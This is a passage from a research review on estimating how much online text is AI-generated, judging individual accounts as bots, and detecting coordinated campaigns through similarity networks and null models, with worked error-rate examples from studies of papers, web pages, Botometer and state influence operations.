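The formula gives the true share if every AI-assisted text contains a marker. The team therefore lengthened the word list until nearly all recent papers contained at least one marker, and treated the highest reliable minimum as an estimate of the share. In simulated data, this estimate was within 2 points of the true share at every level of AI use. But the simulation took the human word frequencies from simulated human texts, so it tested the arithmetic and not the prediction of how people would have written in 2025.

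In a study of 1.2 million full biomedical papers published from 2017 onwards, an estimated 77% of those from 2025 showed some sign of AI assistance anywhere in the text. For December 2025, the estimate was 89%. In random 255-word passages, the December figure was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods.

### A quarter of the public web

The newest large estimate again uses detectors, but corrects their errors separately for each group. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones. They used pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text to find, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how often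 they missed AI writing.

These error rates vary with the type of page. One detector had fewer false positives than the other on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. The team therefore allowed false positive rates to vary with language, length, type of site and how well linked the site was, and carried the uncertainty through to the final figures. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years.

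| Study | Text | What it counts | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Reviews for four AI conferences | Sentences | 2023–24 conferences | 6.5–16.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | US consumer complaints | Sentences | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers | Papers with any sign of AI | December 2025 | 89% |
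| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages | Pages with any AI text | August 2026 | 24% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. A long paper with one AI-edited paragraph counts in full towards the 89%, but would add only a few sentences to a sentence-level estimate.

### From message scores to campaigns

An estimate for a whole platform does not show whether the AI text came from one campaign or from thousands of unconnected people. Investigators used to find campaigns by looking for near-identical messages, but an LLM can word the same message differently every time. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal such campaigns if a large amount of artificial content spread at the same time.

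AI messages are easier to detect in aggregate when they are concentrated in time. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of AI messages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If people wrote all 200 messages on a topic in one hour, it would flag about 10, with a standard deviation of 3. If a model wrote 30 of the 200, it would flag about 26, more than five standard deviations above the all-human average. If the same 30 messages were spread over 30 hours with 200 messages each, the total surplus would be only about one standard deviation. Even in the concentrated case, about a third of the flagged messages would be human.

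*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) developed this into a method that scores each message and then combines the scores by time window, user and topic. To test it, Grimme generated messages with GPT and planted them in real streams of posts. RoBERTa, a smaller language model used as a classifier, was the best of the detectors he tried, and the combined scores recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. Applying the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election, he found a growing volume of AI-written messages and signs of coordination between users, within particular periods and around new topics.

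The synthetic result is stronger than the election result because Grimme knew which messages he had planted, while the election posts have no such ground truth. Supporters who each ask a chatbot for help on the night of a debate would also produce a burst of AI text on one topic. Grouping by user helps, since a campaign may rely on a few prolific accounts, but a surplus that recurs in the same accounts could still come from either software or people.

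### AI text without an agent

People post so much AI text themselves that a high AI share does not establish a minimum number of agents. It would set a maximum on agents' share of the text if agents posted only model-written text and the estimate caught all AI text. For the complaints, that maximum would be 17.7%. But Liang and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, because they cannot reliably detect text that people have heavily edited or that imitates human writing very well. The estimate could therefore entirely miss agents instructed to blend in.

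### When people and models change their words

People may pick up words from chatbots, and some evidence of this already exists in speech. The excess-word method counts a scientist who now writes "crucial" out of habit as an AI user. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than direct use. The flat result for Nature reviews supports this for the first year or so, since a general change in scientific English should have appeared there too. It is weaker evidence for later years, when people had read far more AI text. Some writers have also begun to avoid well-known AI words, which lowers the estimate, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

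Small changes in human vocabulary affect the estimate most where the markers were already common. In 2025, 95% of papers from British institutions contained at least one of 251 markers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 28% of these papers had used AI, which implies a prediction that about 93% would have contained a marker without AI. If changes in people's own writing had raised that figure to 94%, the estimate would drop to about 17%. For all countries together, the prediction was about 84%, and the same one-point change would lower the estimate only from 68% to 66%.

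Holzwarth and colleagues also compare their results with surveys. In one from mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents used LLMs for writing assistance, close to their estimate of 77% of papers that year. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. In surveys from 2024, reported use for various kinds of writing help ranged from 8% to 40%, so almost any estimate would have matched some survey.

Models change their wording as well. Liang and colleagues found that AI use in complaints rose to 15.3% by August 2023 but only to 17.7% a year later. They could not tell whether adoption had levelled off or newer models had become harder to recognise. When they refitted the press release estimates with examples from three GPT models, the newest gave slightly higher figures, so outdated examples probably caused a small underestimate. An analyst can keep updating the examples, but cannot include text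 generated with the private prompts of operators who are trying to hide. The excess-word method needs no examples, and almost all of the 379 markers from 2024 were still elevated in 2025, but its baseline gets older every year.

### What editing does to comparisons

Heavy editing removes the markers, and no method here recovers them. This can distort comparisons between groups that edit differently. Kobak and colleagues found a surplus of about 5 points in British abstracts and 20 in South Korean ones, but they point out that native English speakers may use LLMs just as often and be better at removing unnatural phrases. The gap between the countries could therefore partly reflect editing skill.

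Comparisons between two estimates are most reliable when both are likely to have the same error. In the tests on complaints, a true increase from 0% to 15% appeared as an increase from 1.8% to 17.1%. Both estimates were about 2 points too high, but the change was nearly right because the errors largely cancelled. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews submitted in the last three days before a deadline, and the errors should cancel there too, unless late reviewers also write differently. Where errors differ between groups, analysts can measure them separately. For example, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) corrects its estimates for review papers and for other papers using separate error rates from before LLMs.

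Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 29.5% of .com pages and 5.8% of .gov pages, a gap of 23.6 points before rounding. After they gave both groups the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions, the gap was still 18.9 points. This is good evidence that AI text is more common on commercial sites than on government sites, even if both estimates are somewhat wrong.

These population-level estimates do not apply to individual authors. Of the abstracts that contained "these" in December 2025, about two thirds would have contained it without any AI. "Delves" is much stronger evidence, since about 96% of its uses in 2024 were surplus, but it is absent from most AI-edited abstracts and cannot show whether a person or an agent submitted the text. People can also infer too much about an individual author from detector scores. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put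 its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

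## What has social-bot detection shown about judging accounts one by one?

Researchers who studied bots on Twitter mostly tried to judge every account individually, which is harder than estimating the total number of bots. Their data was free and the bots were much simpler than LLM agents, but many of their judgments were still wrong.

### The minute of the hour

In 2011, the computer scientists Michael Zhang and Vern Paxson published a test that uses only the times of an account's public posts. People post more in the evening than at dawn, but they have little reason to prefer one minute of the hour to another, so their posts should fall evenly across all sixty. A script that runs at the top of every hour puts all its posts in the same minute or two. Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018), in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, used a version that takes an account's 200 most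 recent tweets, sorts them into 15 bins and calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is the number of tweets in a bin and E is the number expected if the tweets are evenly spread, which is 200/15, or 13.3.

For someone who posts at random minutes, χ² averages 14 and exceeds 36 about once in a thousand times. A weather bot that posts every hour on the hour scores 2,800. Partial automation also raises the score. An account with 160 tweets at random minutes and 40 scheduled for the top of the hour would score about 120. A score near zero is also suspicious. A script that posts every seven minutes fills the bins almost evenly and scores about 0.25. Fewer than one in a billion people posting at random minutes would score that low.

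Twitter's rules helped create these patterns. Mittal (2014), in *Broker Bots*, recounts Zhang and Paxson's argument that a cap of 1,000 automated tweets a day forced the busiest bots to limit themselves to about 41 an hour, which gave their posting a regular rhythm. Zhang and Paxson concluded that 16% of active accounts were highly automated.

The test detects accounts that post at regular times, and people sometimes do that. A commuter who sends one in five of their tweets while waiting for the 8.15 train would also score about 120.

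The test also misses many accounts. *@spam* (Grier et al., 2010) collected 3 million tweets with links to spam. Most of the accounts that sent them passed both the timing test and a second test for repeated text. Spammers had stolen these accounts from real people, whose ordinary tweets made up the rest of the record. Accounts that mix scheduled and manual posts are also hard to detect. *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020) searched accounts from a Russian influence operation for gaps between tweets that were close to a multiple of 20 minutes. If tweets were timed at random, about 20% of gaps would fit this pattern. In 2015, about 47% of the trolls exceeded that share, but tweets that looked scheduled rarely made up more than half of any one troll's output.

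Some researchers found that bots were less regular than people. A team at Imperial College London had trouble predicting when automated accounts would tweet, and thought this was because many of these accounts react to outside events. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016) describes spam bots that were active at all hours with very random timing. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) counted both extremely uneven and extremely even posting times as signs of automation.

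### Scores and cutoffs

Since no single clue was reliable, researchers combined them. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* describes an early system that used the regularity of an account's timing, the text of its tweets, and details such as the devices it tweeted from. Most later systems were supervised classifiers. To build one, developers start with accounts that someone has labelled "bot" or "human", calculate hundreds or thousands of features for each account (such as its age, followers, vocabulary and posting times), and use an algorithm to find the combinations that best separate the two groups. The classifier then gives any new account a score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count the account as a bot.

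The most popular of these tools in social science was Botometer, which gives each account a score between 0 and 1. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found 918 Google Scholar results for it in July 2020 (*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, 2020). Botometer's developers advised against calling every account above some score a bot, but researchers who wanted to count bots needed a cutoff and chose very different ones. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 and reported that automated accounts had posted two thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. The political scientists Keller and Klinger used 0.76 and reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots.

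Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer on accounts that a person could classify easily. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bot accounts were openly identified as bots. They added accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled and used for training. A script requested a score for each account every midnight for three months in 2019, which produced 374,724 valid scores for 4,134 accounts.

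Botometer was good at telling members of Congress from bots, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots. The researchers then resampled the accounts so that bots made up 15%, a plausible share for Twitter at the time, and applied two cutoffs from published studies. The second cutoff uses Botometer's "complete automation probability", a separate score meant to estimate the chance that an account is fully automated.

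| Accounts | Cutoff | Flagged accounts that were bots | Bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Score of 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and bots | Score of 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All | Automation probability of 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and bots | Automation probability of 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

At the strict cutoff of 0.76, the classifier missed four in five bots, and even then about 40% of the accounts it flagged were people. The low base rate of bots explains some of these errors, but not why the classifier caught only 10–29% of self-declared bots.

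The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the bots from the main list scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the members of Congress. Two teams studying the same accounts in different weeks could therefore have published different lists of bots.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had flagged at 0.76 and found only one who had, by having Facebook posts go automatically to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts. The developers also released a fourth version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that it was better overall, but thought it still had too little training data in other languages and might still be sensitive to changes over time.

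The developers' strongest defence is that they never offered the score as a verdict. In the paper on the first version, they warned that its measured accuracy would overstate future performance because the training data were ageing. But dropping the cutoff and comparing average scores doesn't solve the problem. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that scores were distributed differently in different all-human groups, so one such group could look more "bot-like" than another.

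### One question, 98% accuracy

On standard datasets, the best classifiers were nearly perfect. MIT researcher Zachary Schutzman told Fast Company Middle East that his team downloaded one of these datasets, trained a simple model and got about 99% accuracy, which they first took for a mistake. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) grew out of that result and examined 28 datasets of accounts that researchers had been using to build and compare bot detectors.

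The team trained very small decision trees, which classify accounts using a few yes/no questions. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, a single question gave 98% accuracy, and at least one other question also worked on its own. On caverlee-2011, a small tree reached 91%. Small trees did nearly as well on most of the other datasets.

One of the questions separated bots from people in cresci-2017 because the dataset's human accounts were reused from a project on natural disasters and had all tweeted the word "earthquake". A classifier trained on this data could learn that people talk about earthquakes and bots don't, which is useless on other data. An early draft of the critique named the wrong project, and the dataset's creators corrected it, but the shortcut exists whichever project supplied the accounts.

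Hays and colleagues found that models trained on one dataset did not work on the others. Even a complex model trained on every dataset but one failed on the one left out. This suggests that simple rules' high accuracy within a dataset does not mean bots are easy to spot. Sorting bots by type, such as spammers and fake followers, didn't help either. Simple rules could separate bots of the same type by dataset, so two researchers' "spam bots" were very different populations. A classifier trained on more datasets may therefore learn more about how researchers collect data than about bots in general.

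Labelling accounts by eye can also introduce bias. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to suspect an account of being a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A classifier trained on such labels can reproduce this bias, and testing it on accounts labelled the same way would not reveal the problem.

### How many Twitter accounts were fake?

These errors reached the public as confident percentages. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *bot or not* (2020), Jonas Kaiser told a German radio station that colleagues kept announcing that some percentage of the accounts in a debate were bots. He said he and Rauchfleisch had published their paper to cast doubt on this practice. Tagesspiegel's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* made the same objection by running Botometer on the accounts of known people. Botometer flagged 12% of German members of parliament, 10% of a list of Nobel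 laureates and 33% of staff at the German news agency dpa. Keller and Klinger's 9.9% for party followers is no higher than any of these rates, so it could have arisen without any bots. That doesn't show there were none, since ordinary followers may have a lower false positive rate than politicians.

The most expensive dispute of this kind came in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw. Twitter had long said that bots made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" users, those who could see ads. Musk suggested the share could be 20% or more. His lawyers relied partly on Botometer, and Twitter's lawyers answered that Botometer had rated Musk's account as very likely a bot.

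Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results show why counting flagged accounts could not have settled this. Their figures for the 0.76 cutoff imply a false positive rate of about 2.5% for all their human accounts and 5.6% for the German politicians. The table shows the results of applying these rates, and the corresponding shares of bots caught, to a platform as its number of bots varies.

| True share of bots | Flagged, with error rates for all accounts | Flagged, with error rates for German politicians and bots |
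|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 6.5% |

If Botometer flagged 5.8% of accounts, an analyst could conclude that 5% were bots, using the right-hand column, or 19%, using the middle one. The two sides' positions differed by about that much. The sides also measured different things. The accounts an outsider could sample were not the same as the users Twitter showed advertisements to, and some automated accounts, such as harmless weather bots, are not fake.

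Twitter's own figure came from staff who used private data to review random samples of users, so outsiders could not check it. Hays and colleagues note that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they have. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before any court ruled on the number.

### From accounts to groups

Cresci's review of the field describes how many researchers moved during the 2010s from supervised classifiers, which examine one account at a time, to methods that look for suspicious similarities within a group of accounts and often need no labeled data. An operator can make each account look ordinary but usually needs many accounts to have much effect, and accounts created and run in bulk tend to have something in common.

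The "Star Wars" botnet consisted of more than 350,000 Twitter accounts that posted random quotations from Star Wars novels, as plenty of fans might. But when plotted together, their stated locations filled two rectangles over Europe and the United States, including stretches of sea and desert. Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, then noticed that these bots had appeared in batches and tweeted only in their first few minutes. They searched for other accounts with this pattern and found a second botnet of more than 500,000. Neither network had many of the features that most detectors looked for. But both discoveries depended on an oddity that nobody had predicted, so we can infer little from them about how many other networks escaped notice.

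Bots often evaded early detection methods by keeping their activity low. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists high posting frequency among the first signs researchers used. But *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) found that retweet bots sold on the black market averaged 12.2 tweets a day, compared with 9.7 for humans, which is far too small a difference to classify accounts by. These bots were easier to recognise by their high share of retweets and by when different accounts retweeted the same post.

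Grouping also helps when the accounts belong to real people. Grier and colleagues grouped spam accounts that posted the same web addresses. One campaign they found, which promised users more followers, used 21,284 accounts and 1,120 addresses that led to 12 domains. About 88% of the accounts were stolen. Any classifier would correctly judge most of their histories to be human, but the shared links exposed the campaign. Suspending every account in the group would mostly have punished people whose accounts had been stolen.

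Judging accounts in groups still requires researchers to decide how much similarity is suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought the move to groups was promising but warned that it would not help researchers who again chose their thresholds arbitrarily.

### Checking detectors without the data

Outsiders could find all these faults because Twitter let them download its data for free. Lundberg and colleagues calculated in 2018 that one free connection could fetch the latest 200 tweets of about 68,000 users a day. In 2023, Twitter ended free access for researchers. The cheapest new plan that allowed much reading cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, enough to fetch 200 tweets each from 50 users. Botometer could no longer score new accounts and relied on stored scores from older data. Reddit also began charging for large-scale access in 2023.

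The change made it much harder to repeat a study like Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's, which needed fresh data on thousands of accounts every day. It also made old datasets harder to repair, because researchers often shared only lists of account numbers and expected others to download the posts again. Even before 2023, so much time had passed that Hays and colleagues left out two datasets shared this way. Botometer's records still have other uses. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) uses its query logs to study when people suspected bots, which doesn't depend on whether the scores were right.

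With little new data, researchers have focused on testing detectors more strictly on existing datasets. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) trains its detector on 13 older datasets and tests it on two later ones. This is closer to real use than randomly splitting one dataset, where the training and test accounts share the same quirks. A random split can also put one user's posts in both the training and test sets, so the classifier only has to recognise a user it has already seen. Lundberg and colleagues avoided this by putting all of each user's tweets in one set or the other.

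*FISSION* (2026) reports that its method correctly identified 98.7% of humans and 99.6% of bots in Cresci15, an old Twitter dataset, but misclassified the same 20 accounts in every repeated run. Of those accounts, 60% had fewer than 20 recorded actions, compared with 23% of the whole dataset. New and quiet users may therefore face more errors than the overall accuracy suggests, although activity in this dataset is also correlated with where the accounts were collected. The study also tested the method on Wikipedia, where it correctly identified about 95% of sockpuppets (extra accounts that one person runs under false names) and 96% of ordinary accounts. The most useful features there were the number of edits per page and the time between edits, so a good result on Twitter doesn't show which features will matter on another site.

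Hays and colleagues recommend training a very simple model alongside any complex one. If both do equally well, the dataset may contain a shortcut. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise researchers to check a sample of results by hand, including every account flagged as a bot where possible. Manual checks are sensible for obvious cases, but *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) found that people did not measurably improve at spotting adaptive bots during its experiment, and that regular social media users did no better than others.

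Very active people are the hardest to include in a test and among the most important. If the people in a test set rarely post, a detector can do well by learning that bots post a lot. Mittal's study avoided this by drawing both its bots and its humans from the accounts that tweeted most during five major news events, including the Boston Marathon bombing. Tweet times did not help distinguish them, and the best classifier was right about 85% of the time.

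## How is hidden coordination between accounts detected?

Accounts under common control often leave similar traces, because the same person or program decides what they all share and when. Investigators therefore compare accounts in pairs and look for groups that resemble each other too closely. Deciding what counts as too close is difficult, because people with the same interests also share the same things, and in a large population some unrelated accounts will match by chance.

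### From shared traces to a similarity network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure that covers most of these methods. An investigator first guesses what coordinated accounts would do alike and chooses a trace that would reveal it, such as links, hashtags, images, retweets or posting times. She drops accounts with too little activity to compare. She then builds a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link, and records how often each account shared each item.

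A match on a rare item is better evidence of coordination than a match on a popular one, so an analyst can give it more weight. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Among 50,000 accounts, a link shared by half of them gets a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by five gets 9.2.

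She then calculates the similarity of every pair of accounts, often using cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for two accounts with no items in common to 1 for two that shared the same items in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts shared two links each, and one link is the same for both. Their similarity is 0.01 if the matching link is popular and the other two are rare, and 0.99 if the matching link is rare and the other two are popular.

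Finally, she keeps only the strongest similarities, perhaps the top 0.5% or 1%. This leaves a similarity network, a graph that links accounts whose traces are similar enough to pass the cutoff. She then reads the posts of each connected group to work out what its members are doing. Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on Twitter with five traces.

| Trace | What linked two accounts | Example of what they found |
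|---|---|---|
| Account names | Using the same name at different times | Six accounts that passed around seven names, some pro-Trump and some anti-Trump, and seemed to seek donations from both sides |
| Images | Posting similar sets of images | 315 accounts in three groups, for or against the Hong Kong protests |
| Hashtags | Posting the same sequence of five or more hashtags in a day | 404 accounts that posted through an app calling for gun control |
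| Retweets | Retweeting similar sets of tweets | Two groups, for and against the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria |
| Posting times | Posting in the same half-hour periods | Accounts promoting cryptocurrencies as their prices jumped |

The researchers chose hashtags because an operator who had a language model reword every post would probably still keep the hashtags that reached the intended audience. Posting times were the least precise signal for finding cryptocurrency schemes, because many of the accounts that posted at the same times were advertising something else.

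### Fast sharing and degrees of coordination

Timing is more useful when combined with another trace. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) summarises a two-step test that Fabio Giglietto and colleagues developed for links on Facebook. The first step finds accounts that shared the same link almost simultaneously, and the second keeps only those that did so repeatedly. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind such tests, which is that many people may share the same links but are unlikely to do so both quickly and repeatedly unless they coordinate.

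The chance that two people share the same link within a minute of each other by coincidence depends on how people find links. If people share a link at random times over a day, two people who share it will do so within a minute of each other about once in 720 times. For four links in a row, the chance is about 1 in 270 billion. But if everyone who shares a news story does so within ten minutes of its publication, two people will share it within a minute of each other 19% of the time, and will do so for four stories in a row about once in 770 times. Fast sharing is normal in some places. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) found that one in ten forwarded posts on Telegram, a messaging service with public channels, appeared within about two minutes of the original.

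*Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* reports that Chinese and Iranian campaigns identified in 2019 showed little or no fast link sharing compared with ordinary accounts, so a test for speed would have missed much of that activity. Later campaigns from both countries did share links quickly.

Giglietto's test needs cutoffs for speed and frequency. Nizzoli and colleagues instead measured coordination on a continuous scale. They collected 11 million tweets from the month before the 2019 UK election and compared what the 10,782 most active retweeters had retweeted. They kept statistically notable similarities of any strength as links between users and found seven communities. Then they removed the links step by step, weakest first, and recorded how long each community held together. A community with a coordination of 0.9 is still largely intact when only the strongest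 10% of links remain.

Supporters of the two main parties formed large communities, each with a small, tightly coordinated core. The most coordinated community, with a score of about 0.9, was a small group campaigning against the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay. When the team instead applied a fixed cutoff of 0.9 to the similarities themselves, only six links remained in the network. Lower cutoffs enlarged the Conservative group much more than the others, so the choice of cutoff could have changed which party looked more coordinated.

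Grading avoids this problem but does not set a threshold for suspicion. The scale is also relative to the population studied. Some links would be in the strongest 10% even if every account acted independently, so a high score must be compared with what would happen by chance.

### How many matches happen by chance

Suppose two unconnected accounts each share 20 links, picked at random from 10,000 equally likely ones. On average they will have 0.04 links in common. The probability of exactly four in common is

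C(20, 4) × C(9,980, 16) / C(10,000, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This comes to about 5.5 in 100 million, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the two accounts are connected. But 50,000 accounts form 1.25 billion pairs, so about 69 pairs will have four links in common by chance.

| Links in common | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected among 50,000 accounts |
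|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 in 1 million | 9,500 |
| 4 | 5.5 in 100 million | 69 |
| 5 | 2.8 in 10 billion | 0.35 |

An investigator who knew this could require five links in common and expect less than one false match. But the right threshold depends on the number of accounts, because ten times as many accounts form a hundred times as many pairs. With 500,000 accounts, about 6,900 pairs would have four links in common by chance. The share of innocent accounts with at least one such match would rise from about 0.3% to 2.7%, so the false positive rate measured on a small sample can be far lower than the rate across a whole platform.

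Real links also vary widely in popularity. Suppose each account shares ten of the 100 most popular links and ten of the other 9,900. Two unconnected accounts then have one popular link in common on average, and nearly 0.9% of pairs have at least four links in common, which is about 11 million pairs among 50,000 accounts. Giving popular links less weight moves these pairs down the ranking, but it does not show how similar two independent accounts would be.

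### Null models for shared traces

To estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance, Silva and colleagues shuffle which account shared which item, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity fixed. A full shuffle for every comparison would take too much computing, so they approximate it by drawing 100,000 random pairs with the same two activity levels as the real pair. The p-value is roughly the share of random pairs that are at least as similar as the real one.

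This can reverse the conclusion about whether a pair is coordinated. In data from a Cuban state campaign, two pairs of accounts both had hashtag similarities of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of random pairs with activity like the less active pair's were that similar, compared with over 90% for the more active pair. Very active accounts use so many of the popular hashtags that they nearly always resemble each other. Under the null model, the typical similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used 10 hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500.

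With 100,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 100,000. If all 1.25 billion pairs in the earlier example were independent, roughly 12,500 of them would have a p-value that low by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore use the p-values to rank accounts rather than to label individual pairs as coordinated. They multiply p-values across links, hashtags and retweets, and then across all of an account's partners, so several moderately unusual similarities can count as much as one extreme similarity.

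The null model doesn't account for topics or communities. Two strangers who support the same football club will share more links than the shuffled data predict, so the excess will look suspicious. The popularity counts may also include the campaign's own posts, which would make the links it promoted look less suspicious.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, showed that results depend heavily on the choice of null model. Using data on 26 state campaigns, they kept what each account had shared and randomised only the times, in four different ways. The crudest versions assume that accounts act at random moments while they are active, so ordinary daily habits and reactions to news are counted as coordination. A stricter version keeps each account's usual hours. The strictest version for viral items draws times from the moments when anyone shared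 the same item, so a burst of interest in a news story is expected under the null model.

The stricter models flagged fewer ordinary accounts but also missed much of the real coordination. If only two accounts shared a link, for example, the record of when it was shared consists of their own times, so those times can't look unusual. Iannucci and colleagues compared the models using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign) with recall (the share of campaign accounts flagged). The median was 0.40 with one of the crude null models, 0.24 with the one that kept usual hours and 0.18 with the one based on each item's popularity over time. They suspect that the crude models did well because these campaigns made little effort to imitate ordinary timing. A campaign that imitated it well would be harder to find.

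Small groups are especially hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues score each pair as −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. One fast method can detect a group of k accounts among n if the average score within the group exceeds

√n / (k − 1)

For 101 coordinated accounts among 10,000, the average must exceed 1, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14 for each pair, so the group would look suspicious even though no single pair would. For 11 accounts, the average must exceed 10, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.00002. In theory, searching every possible set of 11 accounts could succeed with a typical p-value of 0.07, but there are more than 10^36 such sets. These limits are exact only for very large populations and assume pairs are independent.

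Combining several traces makes coordination easier to detect. With four independent traces of equal strength, each needs to be only half as strong for detection as a single trace would have to be. The gain was smaller in the real campaigns, because different accounts took part in different activities and a typical pair shared only one or two of the seven traces.

A dense cluster is weak evidence of a campaign. In 51 combinations of campaign and trace, the null model that preserved accounts' usual hours left too little signal for the theory to predict success. In 47 of them, the search still found a group significantly denser than in shuffled data, but only 15 of those groups contained more campaign accounts than a random selection would. The permutation test showed that the similarities were not randomly arranged, which is also true of ordinary communities.

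Comparison with ordinary accounts can overturn a finding of coordination. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* described apparently orchestrated collaboration between accounts backed by different states. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Pantè and colleagues that added ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence of coordination between states.

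### Tests on campaigns that platforms removed

In 2018, Twitter began publishing the tweets of accounts it had attributed to hidden information campaigns, most of them linked to states. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) used these releases to test a simple rule for detecting astroturfing, in which a campaign's participants pose as independent citizens. The rule flags two accounts if they post the same original message within a minute of each other, or retweet the same messages within a minute of each other at least ten times.

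Across 33 campaigns with more than 50,000 tweets each, the rule caught an average of 74% of the accounts, excluding those that had hardly tweeted. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it caught over 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. These ordinary users lived in the target country and tweeted about as often as the campaign accounts, and a second group had also used the same hashtags at the same time. Random users from around the world would have been too easy to distinguish from the campaign accounts, because they write in different languages and are awake at different hours.

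Even so, if one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, and a test caught 80% of those accounts but wrongly flagged 1% of other users, only about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. The rate of false matches could be higher on a whole platform, where each user has many more chances to match someone than in the comparison group, which was only as large as the campaign. But the campaign accounts formed large connected groups, while ordinary users formed small ones or none, so an investigator could avoid many of the errors by ignoring small groups.

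Twitter may have used similar methods to find these accounts, which would make the test partly circular. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this and offer some evidence against it. Twitter released one Iranian campaign in batches several months apart, even though accounts in different batches had posted the same messages together, which suggests that it was not relying on such matches at the time. The team also included a South Korean campaign whose account names came from the laptops of secret service agents. But no such test can include campaigns that nobody has caught, and those may coordinate differently.

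In other tests, results varied widely between campaigns. Silva and colleagues ranked accounts in nine campaigns and got an average AUROC of about 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. The score was 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but only 0.34 for one Iranian campaign, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's accounts. These figures exclude accounts with too little activity to compare, which left only 124 of 699 accounts in a Chinese campaign.

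*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested whether a classifier trained on some campaigns could recognise a new one. The researchers built daily networks for ten state campaigns and compared them with networks of US Congress members, British MPs, academics and random users. The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 on later activity from campaigns it had trained on, but only 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns, mainly because it wrongly flagged more ordinary activity. Vargas and colleagues thought the method was promising but not ready for use at scale. Nizzoli and colleagues took the result as evidence that such methods can't distinguish authentic from inauthentic coordination in realistic conditions.

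### Coordinated people and fake people

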